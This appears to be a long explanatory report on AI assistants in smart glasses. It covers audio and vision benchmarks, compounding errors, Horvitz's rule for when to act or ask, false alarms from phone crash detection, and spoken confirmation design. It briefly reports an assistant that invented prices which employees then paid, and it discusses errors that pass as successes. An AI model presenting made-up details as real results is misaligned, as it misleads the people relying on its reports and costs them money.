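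The result for two people is more relevant to commands such as ordering a car, where one wrong digit in a house number sends the car to another building. The meeting result matters more for an assistant that listens all day and infers needs from what it overhears. Many of that assistant's errors are harmless, because it can miss several words and still follow a conversation. In the same contest, the best system for answering questions about the meetings got 93.0% of them right, though each question offered four possible answers.

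Noise can reduce accuracy far more than these averages suggest. *WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, contains 3,842 exchanges recorded through glasses in places such as offices, parks and streets near building work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025, got 68.1% right in a quiet office but only 28.6% in wind. GPT-5, which worked from a transcript made by a separate speech recogniser, fell only from 63.0% to 57.1%. The benchmark has 42 recordings in wind, so the exact figures are unreliable, but all the leading models did worse in wind than in a quiet office.

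### Telling a request from other talk

An assistant also has to recognise when someone is talking to it. A wake word helps at the start of a session, but the wearer may later turn to answer a friend. The median session in the everyday trial of VisionClaw lasted 16 minutes, which is ample time for the wearer to speak to someone else.

Lin and colleagues tested whether models would act on 500 genuine requests and stay silent for 582 recordings of speech not meant for the assistant, with the two mixed together. They also tested whether models could turn a request into a correct call to one of eight tools, including a calendar, local search and a music player.

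| Model | Told requests from other talk | Made the correct tool call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 66.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5 with a speech recogniser | 73.8% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.2% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning first | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Meta's test model, one audio track | 85.4% | 58.5% |
| Meta's test model, two audio tracks | 93.9% | 63.9% |

Meta's two versions differ mainly in the sound they receive. One gets a single track that combines the microphones' signals to favour the wearer's voice. The other also gets the track from one microphone, and comparing the two tracks gives it some information about where a voice comes from. Adding the second track reduced errors in separating requests from other talk, from about one in seven to one in 16.

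Words alone seem to be a poor guide to whether someone is addressing the assistant. "Can you book a table for eight?" looks the same in a transcript whether the wearer says it to the glasses or to a colleague. Jin, Pi and colleagues (2026) tested *JOVE-ICE*, a system that divides work between glasses, phone and cloud, using newer open models on written transcripts from the same benchmark. It scored 72.3% on this task, well below the best models that received audio. The models and instructions also differed, so the missing audio may not explain the whole gap.

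The 93.9% score does not distinguish between ignoring a genuine request, which merely irritates the wearer, and acting on someone else's words, which could place an order nobody wanted. The benchmark also covers only ordinary conversation, not deliberate attempts to trick the assistant.

### Choosing the right tool and details

The low tool-call scores partly reflect how well a model follows the benchmark's format. GPT-4o Audio occasionally answered the wearer directly when it should have written a tool call, and Lin and colleagues think its training for spoken output may be the reason. On the written version of the test, Jin and colleagues scored 2.5% when they sent every request to the tool-using part of their system, and 20.2% when software chose where to send each request, because the tool-using part had sometimes made unnecessary calls and searches. A company that tunes one model for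 its own set of functions should do much better.

A correct call needs both the right function and the right values, and a request for a ride has several values that the model can get wrong. Letting Gemini reason before it answered raised its score from 44.4% to 68.1% and delayed the start of its reply by about 0.7 seconds, which matters little for a booking. The delay was much longer on questions that required search results, at 9.2 seconds compared with 1.5.

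The assistant must also decide whether a request continues the previous conversation. When Jin and colleagues tested this on 199 requests from multi-turn conversations, the system made only three mistakes. In one, it may have treated a follow-up question about hotels near a China Telecom office as a new conversation, which would have cut it off from what the wearer had said before. An assistant that makes this mistake when the wearer says "Make it for two people" can't tell what "it" refers to.

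### Identifying what the wearer means

Some requests depend on what is in front of the wearer. In *WearVQA*, Chang, Huang and colleagues collected 2,520 questions about pictures taken with Meta's glasses, such as what a price label says or how many objects are on a table. More than half the pictures had a fault common in wearable cameras, such as blur, poor light or a hand in front of the object. GPT-4o, the best model they tested in full, answered 58.5% of the questions correctly when the picture had no such fault and 45.5% when it did.

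Glasses would do better than this in everyday use, because the researchers removed every question that all their main models answered correctly. Newer models don't necessarily answer the remaining questions correctly. In November 2026, Jin and colleagues reported that a newer but fairly small open model scored 51.9% on the same benchmark, almost the same as GPT-4o's overall 51.5%. The largest models now available may well score higher.

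The model can also receive a worse picture than the one the camera took. According to Yuan and colleagues, most commercial glasses have cameras of 12 to 16 megapixels. But most of the pictures in Chang and colleagues' benchmark measured about 720 by 1,280 pixels, which is less than one megapixel and easy for glasses to send over wifi. Liu and colleagues say VisionClaw had trouble with receipts because small objects are difficult to capture, and its image compression may have made this worse. If so, sending one sharp picture when the wearer asks about a document might help more than using a better model.

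Sometimes an assistant gets a request wrong because it doesn't check the camera image. To save time and computation, Jin and colleagues' system first predicts from the words whether a request needs a picture. It missed some that did, such as "Why do cacti have different shapes?", asked by someone looking at particular cacti. These misses were the main reason its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.0 on another. The question about cacti can get a fluent answer that has nothing to do with the plants in view. By contrast, when a reviewer asked Google's glasses about "this thing", Gemini replied that it didn't know what he meant.

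Jin and colleagues replayed 428 real requests from wearers of three models of glasses, and more than 30% were simple commands such as changing the volume, opening an app or calling a contact. The share in everyday use is probably higher, because they had removed duplicates and people say "volume up" far more often than they ask about a particular plant. An assistant that handles these commands well could therefore have a low overall error rate and still do badly at bookings.

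### Operating the app

Once the assistant has the right details, it must enter them correctly in another company's service. In a laboratory test, VisionClaw found the right book on Amazon and handled the cart correctly in all 12 attempts. This was a short task on a familiar site, with no login page and no price change partway through.

In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, an independent trial for the technology site Android Authority, Singh (2026) let Gemini handle grocery shopping, food orders and rides on a phone. He found the experience futuristic but not perfect. The trial is useful because Google's glasses rely on the phone for such tasks, but one reviewer's errands are too few to give an error rate, and a phone trial doesn't cover the problems of hearing and seeing through glasses.

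*Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) compared its own system with several commercial smart glasses, using identical prompts in the same environments. Independent raters watched recordings of the tests without knowing which system they were judging. The research system completed more tasks than any of the commercial devices. The researchers used recordings rather than live sessions so that differences in hardware and internet connections wouldn't affect the ratings. This makes the comparison of the AI fairer, but a wearer's request can still fail when the connection drops.

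### How errors at different stages combine

Suppose the traveller holds up a printed invitation and says, "Get me a ride to this address." The assistant must hear the words, recognise them as a request, read the address and operate the ride app. If each stage works 97% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all four work is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.89.

This rate is about the same as in the earlier example of six stages that each succeed 98% of the time. Someone who made ten such requests a day, the average VisionClaw reports for its own team, would see roughly one failure a day.

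The stages are unlikely to be fully independent. Wind makes it harder both to hear the words and to tell who is speaking, so the same request may fail at two stages. If all the failures affected the same three requests in every 100, the assistant would succeed 97% of the time. If no two failures affected the same request, it would succeed 88% of the time. Assuming independence therefore gives a success rate close to the worst case. But failures tend to cluster in places such as a windy street, where someone is likely to want a car.

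One weak stage lowers the success rate more than small improvements elsewhere can raise it. If the assistant reads the address correctly only 70% of the time and the other three stages each succeed 97% of the time, about 64% of requests succeed. Making those three stages perfect would raise that only to 70%. Results from a quiet room, or from a phone where the user types the address, can therefore overstate how well the assistant works on glasses.

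Requests that take more actions have more chances to fail. Requests to VisionClaw took an average of 3.2 tool actions, and one took 27. If each action worked 97% of the time and the agent couldn't recover from a failure, a 27-action request would succeed 44% of the time.

Multiplying the rates may exaggerate the problem, because agents can recover from some mistakes. An agent that taps the wrong button can often go back, and a language model can sometimes work out a misheard word from the rest of the sentence. When one VisionClaw user asked about a printed paper that had moved out of view, the system completed the request using an earlier image. But an agent can correct a mistake only if something reveals it. A failed login produces an error message, but if the agent misreads a house number, the booking usually goes through with no sign that the address is wrong.

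### Mistakes that look like success

If the assistant fails outright, the wearer can ask again or take out the phone. A plausible mistake is more dangerous because the wearer has no reason to do either. If the assistant reads 18 Mill Lane as 13 Mill Lane, the booking looks normal and a car arrives. The Meta employees who paid prices that Muse had invented had a similar problem, since the prices were evidently believable.

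Benchmark scores often don't reflect this distinction. On factual questions, *WearVox* gives no marks to a model that says it isn't sure, just as it gives none for a confident wrong answer. *WearVQA* also counts a refusal to answer as incorrect. This makes sense for comparing how much models can do, but it can make a cautious assistant look as unreliable as a reckless one. Liu and colleagues also combined missing and incorrect information in their count of failed tasks, although it is easier to notice that a receipt note has no total than that its total is wrong.

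For an assistant that acts, the rate of plausible mistakes (those that look like successes) is more useful than overall accuracy. One assistant might fail to book 11 rides in 100 and report every failure, while another books 95 correctly and sends five cars to the wrong address. The second succeeds more often, but its wearer has to find the five wrong bookings with nothing to indicate which they are, whereas the first assistant's wearer knows which 11 rides to book again.

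## What mistakes cost and when asking is worth it

An assistant that sends five out of every 100 cars to the wrong address may be good enough for someone going out to dinner but useless for someone with a flight to catch. The amount of checking it needs depends on how serious its mistakes are as well as how often it makes them.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz gave a rule for weighing the harm of a mistake against the bother of asking. He used it in LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each email its user opened and estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. A wearable assistant has the same three options when the wearer may want a ride. Mutlu calls Horvitz's work the foundational framework for proactive systems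 in slides for an interaction design course.

### When acting beats doing nothing

Horvitz starts from four possible outcomes, since the assistant either acts or doesn't and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Only the difference between acting and not acting affects the choice, so doing nothing can count as zero. A wanted action then benefits the user by *B*, and an unwanted one harms them by *C*.

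If *p* is the probability that the assistant is right, acting is worth, on average,

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is more than zero, and so better than doing nothing, when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a mistake does as much harm as a correct action does good, the assistant should act whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold rises to 90%.

In LookOut, *p* was only the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, because the user could still edit the appointment before saving it. An assistant that books rides needs a stricter definition, the probability that the wearer wants a car and that the booking has the correct destination, pickup point and time.

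The threshold also depends on the user's circumstances. Horvitz points out that it rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to act does more harm. The threshold should differ between actions too. ContextAgent, the research system that acts without asking, applies the same cutoff score to setting a timer and booking an Uber. A needless timer does almost no harm, so under Horvitz's rule booking an Uber would require a much higher score.

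### When asking beats acting

Suppose that asking costs the wearer an amount *a* in time and attention, and that the wearer then catches a share *r* of the errors. The assistant pays *a* on every request, including the correct ones. In return, it avoids the cost *C* in a share *r* of the cases where it was wrong, which make up 1 − *p* of the total. Asking therefore beats acting when

*r*(1 − *p*)*C* > *a*.

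The benefit *B* doesn't appear because a correct booking goes through whether or not the assistant asks. This assumes that the wearer approves every correct booking and that rejecting a wrong one causes no further loss.

Asking also has to beat doing nothing, which it does when

*pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C* > *a*.

Together, the formulas usually give two thresholds for *p*. The assistant should stay silent below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the higher one. LookOut's users could set both thresholds themselves, or enter values for the outcomes and let the program calculate the thresholds.

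### A ride to the airport

The figures in this example are made up. The assistant books the right ride for a traveller 90% of the time. Confirming a ride aloud takes 16 seconds, the length of a forty-word summary. That time costs $0.20 if the traveller values it at $45 an hour. When the assistant books the wrong ride, the traveller notices soon afterwards and pays a $5 cancellation fee.

If the traveller catches every error when asked, asking saves an average of 0.1 × $5 = $0.50 per ride, which is more than the $0.20 it costs. Asking breaks even if they catch 40% of errors. If they catch only 30%, it saves $0.15, and the assistant should book without asking.

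Now suppose the traveller doesn't notice until the car reaches LaGuardia, and missing the flight from JFK costs $400. Even at a catch rate of 30%, asking saves 0.3 × 0.1 × $400 = $12 per ride, 60 times what it costs.

But even when asking is better than acting, it can be worse than leaving the traveller to book by hand. Suppose a correct booking is worth $2 to the traveller because it saves them from putting down a bag to use the phone. The table shows the average value of each option per ride, counting a booking made by hand as zero.

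| Option | Mistake costs $5 | Mistake costs $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant books without asking | $1.30 | −$38.20 |
| Assistant asks, traveller catches every error | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Assistant asks, traveller catches 30% of errors | $1.25 | −$26.40 |
| Traveller books on the phone | $0 | $0 |

When a mistake costs $400 and the traveller catches 30% of errors, asking before booking is better than booking without asking, but using the phone is better than either. The traveller would have to catch at least 96% of errors for asking to be as good as using the phone. This assumes that they make no mistakes on the phone, but it is still a good reason for Google to hand the last step of an expensive purchase back to the user.

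The same policy is wasteful for cheap mistakes. If the traveller has to find and unlock the phone to confirm, that might take a minute, which costs $0.75. This is more than the $0.50 that confirming could save on the $5 mistake, even if the traveller catches every error.

A low catch rate also makes asking useful in fewer cases. For the $5 mistake, a traveller who catches every error should want the assistant to ask whenever it is between 10% and 96% likely to be right. If the traveller catches only 30% of errors, that range shrinks to between about 67% and 87%. When the assistant should ask therefore depends on how well wearers check details they can only hear, which researchers have to measure.

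Asking a better question can improve the result more than raising or lowering the threshold. If the assistant's main doubt is which airport the traveller means, it can ask "JFK or LaGuardia?" and skip the summary. The question takes about two seconds to say and directs the traveller's attention to the detail that could cost $400. Horvitz similarly recommends doing less but doing it correctly when the assistant is unsure. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and let the user choose.

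### What the formula leaves out

The cost *C* covers only the wearer's losses, but the assistant's mistakes can also harm people who get none of the convenience. A driver who goes to the wrong hotel entrance loses time, and a colleague may act on a message the wearer never meant to send. If the assistant ignores these losses, it will set its threshold too low.

The ProAgent recordings showed that help can lose its value within minutes, so if the wearer finishes a conversation before answering a question, the assistant may miss its chance to help. The formula doesn't account for this, because it gives a correct action the same value whether it happens at once or after the wearer answers. But asking immediately isn't always right either. Horvitz found that people took longer to want scheduling help when an email was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it.

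Averages understate how much an irreversible mistake can harm one person. A 1% chance of losing $40,000 has the same average cost as a certain loss of $400, but it could ruin someone who has no savings. A company that handles a million bookings can plan around averages, but a single mistake can do a wearer lasting harm, such as when the assistant tells their employer they are looking for another job. For such actions, it makes sense to set a higher threshold for certainty than the formula gives. If a company makes an action reversible, for example by letting the wearer cancel a car for free within two minutes, *C* falls and the assistant can ask less often.

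The formula also depends on an accurate value of *p*. An assistant is well calibrated if about 90% of the actions it rates as 90% certain are right. Suppose it gives that rating to rides of which only 70% are right. With a $5 fee and a catch rate of 30%, it would calculate that asking saves $0.15 and book without asking, when asking would really save $0.45. An overconfident assistant therefore asks too rarely, and the wearer won't know which bookings it should have asked about. The assistant may also have no usable score when it has to decide, because a tool call may not record how uncertain the assistant is.

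Finally, the formula treats each question separately, but approval fatigue means that one question can affect how carefully the wearer answers the next. A question about a coffee may be worth asking by itself, but it may be a mistake if it is the twentieth that day and makes the wearer less careful with the next one, about a flight.

### When silence counts as a yes

If a user didn't answer LookOut's question, the program treated the silence as a no. In one of its modes, an animated character then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz assumed that a silent user was probably busy.

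Phones and watches that detect accidents are designed on the opposite assumption, because a silent user may be unconscious. They are the most widely used devices that take serious action based on an inferred need, and they provide several years of evidence about what happens when that inference is wrong.

Apple turns Crash Detection on by default on iPhones from the iPhone 14 and on recent Apple Watches. The device uses its motion sensors, satellite position, air pressure sensor and microphone to recognise a severe car crash, according to The Colorado Sun. It then sounds an alarm and shows an alert for ten seconds, during which the user can call for help or dismiss the alert. If the user does neither, a 30-second countdown begins. The phone makes loud whoops, vibrates and flashes its lights, while the watch taps hard on the wrist. When the countdown ends, the device calls the emergency services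 and plays a recorded message that gives its estimated position and reports that the user isn't responding. It also sends a message to any emergency contacts the user has chosen.

Fall Detection, which works only on the watch, requires more evidence before it calls. If the wearer moves after a hard fall, the watch waits for an answer and doesn't call automatically. Apple says that if the wearer stays still for about a minute, the watch starts a 30-second countdown and then calls. The feature turns on automatically for users who have entered an age of 55 or over. Automatic calls work only if the user has turned on wrist detection, which helps the watch avoid reporting a fall when it has dropped off a table.

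These features have helped badly injured people. In August 2023, an iPhone alerted the emergency services and a friend after Hannah Ralph crashed on a road in rural Ontario, according to India Today NE's *Apple iPhone's Crash Detection feature saves life of injured driver*. She had broken her pelvis and femurs, fractured her skull and neck, and lost a lot of blood. In two reports from July 2026, *Apple Watch SOS Feature Helps Save A Man Who Was Knocked Unconscious* (Heisler, 2026) describes how a watch helped responders reach a seriously injured mountain biker, and *Man credits Apple Watch with saving his life after collapsing at home* (Miller, 2026) is about a man in Cincinnati.

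Such stories show that the devices can work, but not how often, because few people would tell a reporter that their watch did nothing when they fell. One woman did, in The New York Times' *‘My Watch Thinks I’m Dead’* (2023). She said her watch regularly raised the alarm while she taught spin classes, then failed to call after she fell hard running for a bus.

### The ski season of 2022–23

Apple introduced Crash Detection in September 2022. When the ski season began, falls in the snow started to trigger both it and the older Fall Detection on watches.

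Dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, which has four ski areas, received 71 automated crash reports in one December weekend, The Colorado Sun reported. None involved an emergency. Eastman's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* lists the county's monthly totals as 111 in November, 338 in December and 524 in January. The table adds figures from other parts of Colorado (The Colorado Sun and Steamboat Pilot's *Skiers and riders might be calling 911 without even knowing*) and from Minnesota and Japan (Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* and Digital Trends).

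| Area | Automated or false calls that winter |
|---|---|
| Pitkin County, Colorado | 15 to 20 a day |
| Vail, Colorado | About 20 a day |
| Grand County, Colorado | 20 to 30 a day |
| Routt County, Colorado | Up to 40 on a busy snow day |
| Cook County, Minnesota | 155, counting from 1 December |
| A resort area in Nagano, Japan | 134 from 16 December to 23 January |
| A ski area in Gifu, Japan | 135 from 1 to 23 January |

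Each call takes time because the dispatcher can't tell whether the skier is fine or unconscious. In Summit County, dispatchers called the device back. If nobody answered, a sergeant tried by phone and text, then asked the ski patrol to check the location. On the morning The New York Times visited, 11 of the 30 calls were crash reports, and more kept arriving while staff tried to get an ambulance through traffic to a 78-year-old driver who was struggling to breathe. The sheriff of Cook County, which has one dispatcher on duty at a time, estimated that his staff had spent nearly 30 hours on the 155 false calls, or about 12 minutes per call.

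The countdown was supposed to let skiers cancel these emergency calls, but many never noticed it through helmets and thick clothing. A skier's failure to respond is evidence of an injury only if an uninjured skier would have noticed the countdown. In terms of Horvitz's rule, the countdown was a question that failed to catch many mistaken calls.

The false calls also made real ones less likely to get help. Trina Dummer, who ran Summit County's centre, said her staff were becoming desensitised. In Grand County, the sheriff told dispatchers to stop following up automated calls from the slopes when nobody spoke. He reasoned that none had been real so far and that another skier would usually find anyone who was hurt. But even Summit County's record of 71 false alarms in 71 calls can't establish that silent calls are safe to ignore, because it is consistent with a true rate of up to about one real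 emergency in 25 calls.

But Suzie Butterfield, a dispatch supervisor in Summit County, Utah, which was getting three to five calls a day, told skiers to leave the feature on because someone could hit a tree, lose consciousness and lie where other skiers couldn't see them, AppleInsider reports. She and the Grand County sheriff disagree partly about how likely it is that someone else will call. Their workloads may also play a part, since his dispatchers were getting several times as many calls as hers.

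### What Apple changed

Apple adjusted the iPhone's crash detection in late November 2022 and the watch's in mid-December, according to MacRumors (2023). The calls to Summit County kept rising through January. That doesn't prove the updates failed, because many owners hadn't installed them and skiing picks up over the same months. In mid-January, Apple sent four employees to watch the county's dispatchers work for a day.

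MacRumors' *Apple Directs Users Not to Hang Up on Operators* (2023) reports that by April, Apple had made further changes and had begun telling people not to hang up on an accidental call. Staying on the line to say "I'm fine" saves the dispatcher from calling back.

Apple has also given users more time to cancel. An earlier version of its instructions describes a ten-second alert and a ten-second countdown, while the current version gives users 40 seconds in total. The extra time helps a skier who has to dig a phone out of a jacket. It also delays help for an injured driver by 20 seconds, but that is usually a small part of the time an ambulance takes to arrive.

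Dave Rossi, Summit County's communications director, told Fox Business that he wanted the phone to cancel the call if the user started moving again. Fall Detection already uses movement similarly. This would work for skiers, who usually get up and carry on, but it might fail if a car kept rolling after a crash or an ambulance crew picked up the phone.

False alarms have continued outside ski areas, often because people are separated from their phones. In July 2026, a man riding an off-road vehicle on Kruzof Island in Alaska dropped his phone, setting off an emergency call he probably didn't know about. State troopers, Forest Service staff and a medic crossed by boat and drove several miles of old logging road before they found the phone, according to KCAW's *Dropped cell phone triggers emergency alert on Kruzof Island* (2026). According to Salaz's *Rist Canyon Volunteer Fire Department Warns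 of False Automated 911 Alerts*, this Colorado department receives about five false automated alerts for every real emergency, and the typical cause is a phone left on the roof of a car.

A fire department in Manitoba received 12 iPhone alerts in part of 2026, of which four were genuine, according to Head Topics' *iPhone crash detection feature causes false alarm surge*, a rewrite of a CTV report. The department now sends a smaller team at first. One of the genuine alerts was for a fiery collision between two lorries, and the crew was on the road before anyone called. Sending a smaller team first is better than ignoring silent calls, because each false alarm ties up fewer firefighters and someone still gets to the scene.

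### Why most alarms about rare events are false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a serious crash happens once in every 100,000 days of wear, and a device detects 95% of these crashes but raises a false alarm once every 10,000 days. Each wearer would get a false alarm only about once every 27 years, but across all wearers there would be more than ten false alarms for every crash detected.

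Over a million days of wear, however, there will be ten crashes, of which the device will detect 9.5 on average. It will also raise 100 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

9.5 / (9.5 + 100) ≈ 9%.

Detecting more crashes would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. If the device caught every crash, ten of 110 alarms would be real, which is still about 9%. Halving the false alarms would raise the share to 16%. For half the alarms to be real, the device could raise a false one only about once in 105,000 days.

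With this detector, a wearer would get a false alarm about once every 27 years on average, but a dispatch centre that covers 100,000 wearers would get about ten false alarms a day and one real one. The proportion of false alarms is even higher on a ski slope, because severe car crashes are rarer there and hard falls are common.

Fall detection follows the same pattern. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* describes a trial in which 23 people at high risk of falling carried phones for a total of 2,070 days. The system classified nearly 15 million movements and detected 27 of the 37 falls. It raised a false alarm only once every 46 days, yet 62.5% of its alarms were false. Stumbles caused about two-fifths of the false alarms, so the system was often reacting to a near-fall. Real alarms were relatively frequent only because the participants fell so often,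 about once every 56 days.

In a home alarm programme for people aged 75 and over, which included fall sensors, only 22 of 1,897 alarms were real emergencies, according to *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds*. People who press a button themselves also raise many false alarms. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* analysed 4,409 alarms from Czech emergency devices, nearly all triggered by hand. More than half were accidental, and 16.6% needed intervention.

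### Why calling by default may still be right

If only 9% of alarms are real, there are between ten and eleven false ones for each real one. Under Horvitz's rule, the device should still call if the good done by one real call outweighs the harm done by that many false ones. If each false call costs $200 in staff time, the false calls cost about $2,100 for each real one, which most people would consider reasonable for reaching an unconscious driver sooner.

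Asking for a clear yes before calling would avoid nearly all the false calls, but it would fail the people who need the feature most, such as an unconscious driver. The countdown lets wearers cancel a false alarm and still places the call if they can't respond. If wearers cancelled 80 of the 100 false alarms in the example and no injured person cancelled a real one, 32% of the remaining calls would be genuine. If wearers cancelled only 20 because of helmets and jackets, the figure would be about 11%.

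This argument holds only while dispatchers respond to silent calls. Once a county starts ignoring them, a real call from the slopes does little good, and the false ones still take up an operator's time. Apple decides how sensitive the detector is, but public dispatch centres handle most of its mistakes, so the company has less reason to reduce them. Dummer suggested that Apple run its own call centre to screen the alarms. Apple, which can do most to reduce false alarms, would then pay to handle them, but screening would also add a step between an injured person and an ambulance.

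Few actions by a wearable assistant resemble an emergency call. If someone doesn't answer a question about a $140 fare, they are probably busy, and waiting does little harm. The assistant should take their silence as a no, as LookOut did.

A closer case is the traveller asleep at the gate after a cancelled flight. Suppose a hotel room is worth $80 more to them than it costs, if they need one. If the assistant can cancel for free, an unneeded booking causes perhaps $2 worth of trouble, and booking makes sense when the chance that they need the room is above about 2%. If the room costs $160 and is non-refundable, the threshold is 67%. If only the traveller were affected, the 2% threshold would justify reserving a refundable room without an answer. But on a night when hundreds of people are stranded, holding a room for someone who has already gone to a friend's house prevents another passenger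 from booking it.

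## Whether a confirmation without a screen is a real check

Suppose a traveller outside a hotel uses audio glasses to arrange a ride to the airport. When the assistant asks "Shall I book it?", the traveller has to judge the ride from a sentence they hear once, and can say yes in half a second. The question protects them only if they would say no to a ride to the wrong airport.

Designers of telephone services met this problem in the 1990s, when callers had no screen and speech recognition was poor, and they used two kinds of confirmation. In explicit confirmation, the system asks a question only to check what it heard, such as "Do you want to go to JFK?" In implicit confirmation, it mentions what it heard while moving on, as in "What time do you want to leave for JFK?" Answering that question accepts JFK, so a caller who meant LaGuardia has to object. On glasses, the equivalents are "Shall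 I book it?" and "Booking a car to Terminal 2."

### What the telephone trials found

*Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, by Danieli and Gerbino, compares two versions of an Italian train enquiry service tested in 1993. The version with explicit confirmation once misheard Torino as Trento, asked whether the caller wanted to go from Trento to Milan, and then went back through the details one question at a time. The version with implicit confirmation misheard Milano as Merano and asked what time the caller wanted to leave Merano.

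| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls, 20 newcomers | 77.6% | 51.0% |
| Average length, newcomers | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Successful calls, 15 laboratory staff | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Average length, staff | 5 min 9 s | 2 min 59 s |

Explicit confirmation took longer per call but failed much less often. If newcomers had kept calling back until they succeeded, with the same odds each time, they would have needed about 6 minutes 46 seconds per answer with explicit confirmation and 6 minutes 32 seconds with implicit confirmation, a difference of only about 14 seconds. Staff would still have saved about 1 minute 45 seconds with implicit confirmation.

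The two versions also differed in other ways. The explicit one offered more information about each train, which made its calls longer. It also continued when speech recognition failed, while the other gave up after three requests to repeat. Both understood only 51% of the newcomers' sentences. Glasses in 2026 recognize speech better than that, so explicit confirmation would save fewer requests but still add time to every one.

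The way people respond to mistakes has probably changed less. In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) analysed 120 calls by 20 people to two Dutch train timetable systems. When an explicit question contained a mistake, callers replied in 3.4 words on average, and 57% of the replies included a "no" or something similar. When an implicit question contained one, callers used 7.1 words on average, and only 15% of the replies included a "no". An implicit question asks for one thing and takes another for granted, so the caller has to reject the assumption as well as answer.

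An assistant that listens only for "no" would therefore miss many objections. Waiting for a clear "yes" works better. After explicit questions, 94% of the mistakes were followed by a reply without a "yes", and 88% of the replies without a "yes" followed a mistake. But some callers gave answers like "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel", and glasses that book at the first "yes" would send them to the wrong station.

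Silence is a bigger problem for implicit confirmation. After a mistaken implicit question, callers said nothing about 10% of the time, though that was only three of 29 cases. The timetable system then asked again, because it couldn't continue without an answer. A statement like "Booking a car to Terminal 2" doesn't need an answer, so an assistant that goes ahead unless someone objects would have acted on the mistake in all three cases.

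Neither study reports how often people notice mistakes. Before analysing the replies, Krahmer and colleagues left out the cases in which callers accepted a wrong detail, so their figures describe only how people object once they have noticed a mistake.

They recommend starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit at the first sign of trouble, such as a long or hesitant reply. They also cite a finding that a speech recogniser got 16% of callers' sentences wrong when it had understood the previous one, but 44% after an error, probably because people over-articulate when they repeat themselves. If the traveller's first attempt to correct an address fails, the assistant would do better to show the choice on the phone than to ask a third time.

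### What a ride confirmation has to convey

A wearer can catch a mistake by ear only if they already know the right answer, and they are much more likely to know it for some of the five details of a ride than for others.

| Detail | What the wearer has to know |
|---|---|
| Pickup point | Which street or entrance they are standing at |
| Destination | The airport and terminal, or the exact street and number |
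| Fare | Roughly what the trip usually costs |
| Type of car | Whether that class has room for the luggage |
| Payment method | Which card the last four digits belong to |

Reading a card's last four digits aloud does little to help travellers check a booking. Most know their airport, but far fewer could say whether the card ending in 4417 is their own or their employer's.

A list of details is also harder to check by ear than on a screen. The wearer hears each detail while still thinking about the last, and can't glance back from the fare to the destination as they could when reading. Some details sound alike, such as 13 and 30, or Terminal B and Terminal D. The wearer can ask to hear the sentence again, but probably won't unless they already suspect a mistake.

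Imagine that an old calendar entry has led the assistant to choose LaGuardia for a traveller who is flying to Lisbon from JFK. A bad confirmation would be:

> "I found a standard car that can pick you up at 45 West 44th Street in about six minutes and take you to LaGuardia Terminal B for an estimated $58.40, charged to the Visa ending in 4417. Shall I book it?"

With the numbers spoken out, this is about 50 words and takes 20 seconds. The mistake comes about ten seconds in, between an address the traveller may not recognise and a price that sounds normal. A better version would be:

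> "LaGuardia, for your 6:40 flight to Chicago. Front entrance, $58. Book it?"

This confirmation takes less than six seconds and opens with the detail that, if wrong, could make the traveller miss the flight. It also gives the assistant's reason, so a traveller who doesn't notice "LaGuardia" may still notice "Chicago". They can check "front entrance" by looking around, which often isn't possible with a street number.

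The short version leaves out the car and the card. That is reasonable if both are the same as last time, and the assistant should mention them when they aren't. But if the assistant wrongly concludes that nothing has changed, the wearer can't find out by listening.

Reading everything out and checking it piece by piece isn't a good alternative because it can be slow. On *Dialogos*, a telephone travel service from the 1990s, 60% of users gave and confirmed all their details in under a minute. The other 40% took longer, by which time most people could have booked the car on a phone.

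The least useful question for the assistant to ask is whether it may use a tool, such as "Allow the assistant to use the ride app?", because the wearer can't judge a ride from the name of an app. Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, often ask this kind of question. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the request for approval showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

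### Voice, gesture, wrist, lens and phone

How the assistant presents the booking and how the wearer answers are separate choices, so a nod can answer either a spoken sentence or text in the lens. The presentation affects whether the wearer notices a mistake. The method of answering affects whether they can approve by accident and whether anyone can later tell who approved. The ratings below are judgements based on how each channel works, since nobody seems to have tested all five on the same bookings.

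| Channel | Accidental approval | Evidence of who approved | Walking or in company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken "yes" | Likely in conversation | Weak, unless software checks the voice | Hands-free, but wind interferes and others overhear |
| Nod or hand gesture | Likely for a nod, less so for a gesture held for a second | Only that someone wearing the glasses answered | Silent, but people nod at each other and move their heads as they walk |
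| Tap or pinch at the wrist | Possible when gripping a bag | Good if the device locks when it leaves the wrist | Discreet, though a tap needs the other hand |
| Text in display glasses | Depends on how the wearer answers | Depends on how the wearer answers | Private and easy to reread, but distracting near traffic |
| Tap on an unlocked phone | Unlikely | Strong if the phone checks a face, fingerprint or PIN | The wearer has to free a hand and look down |

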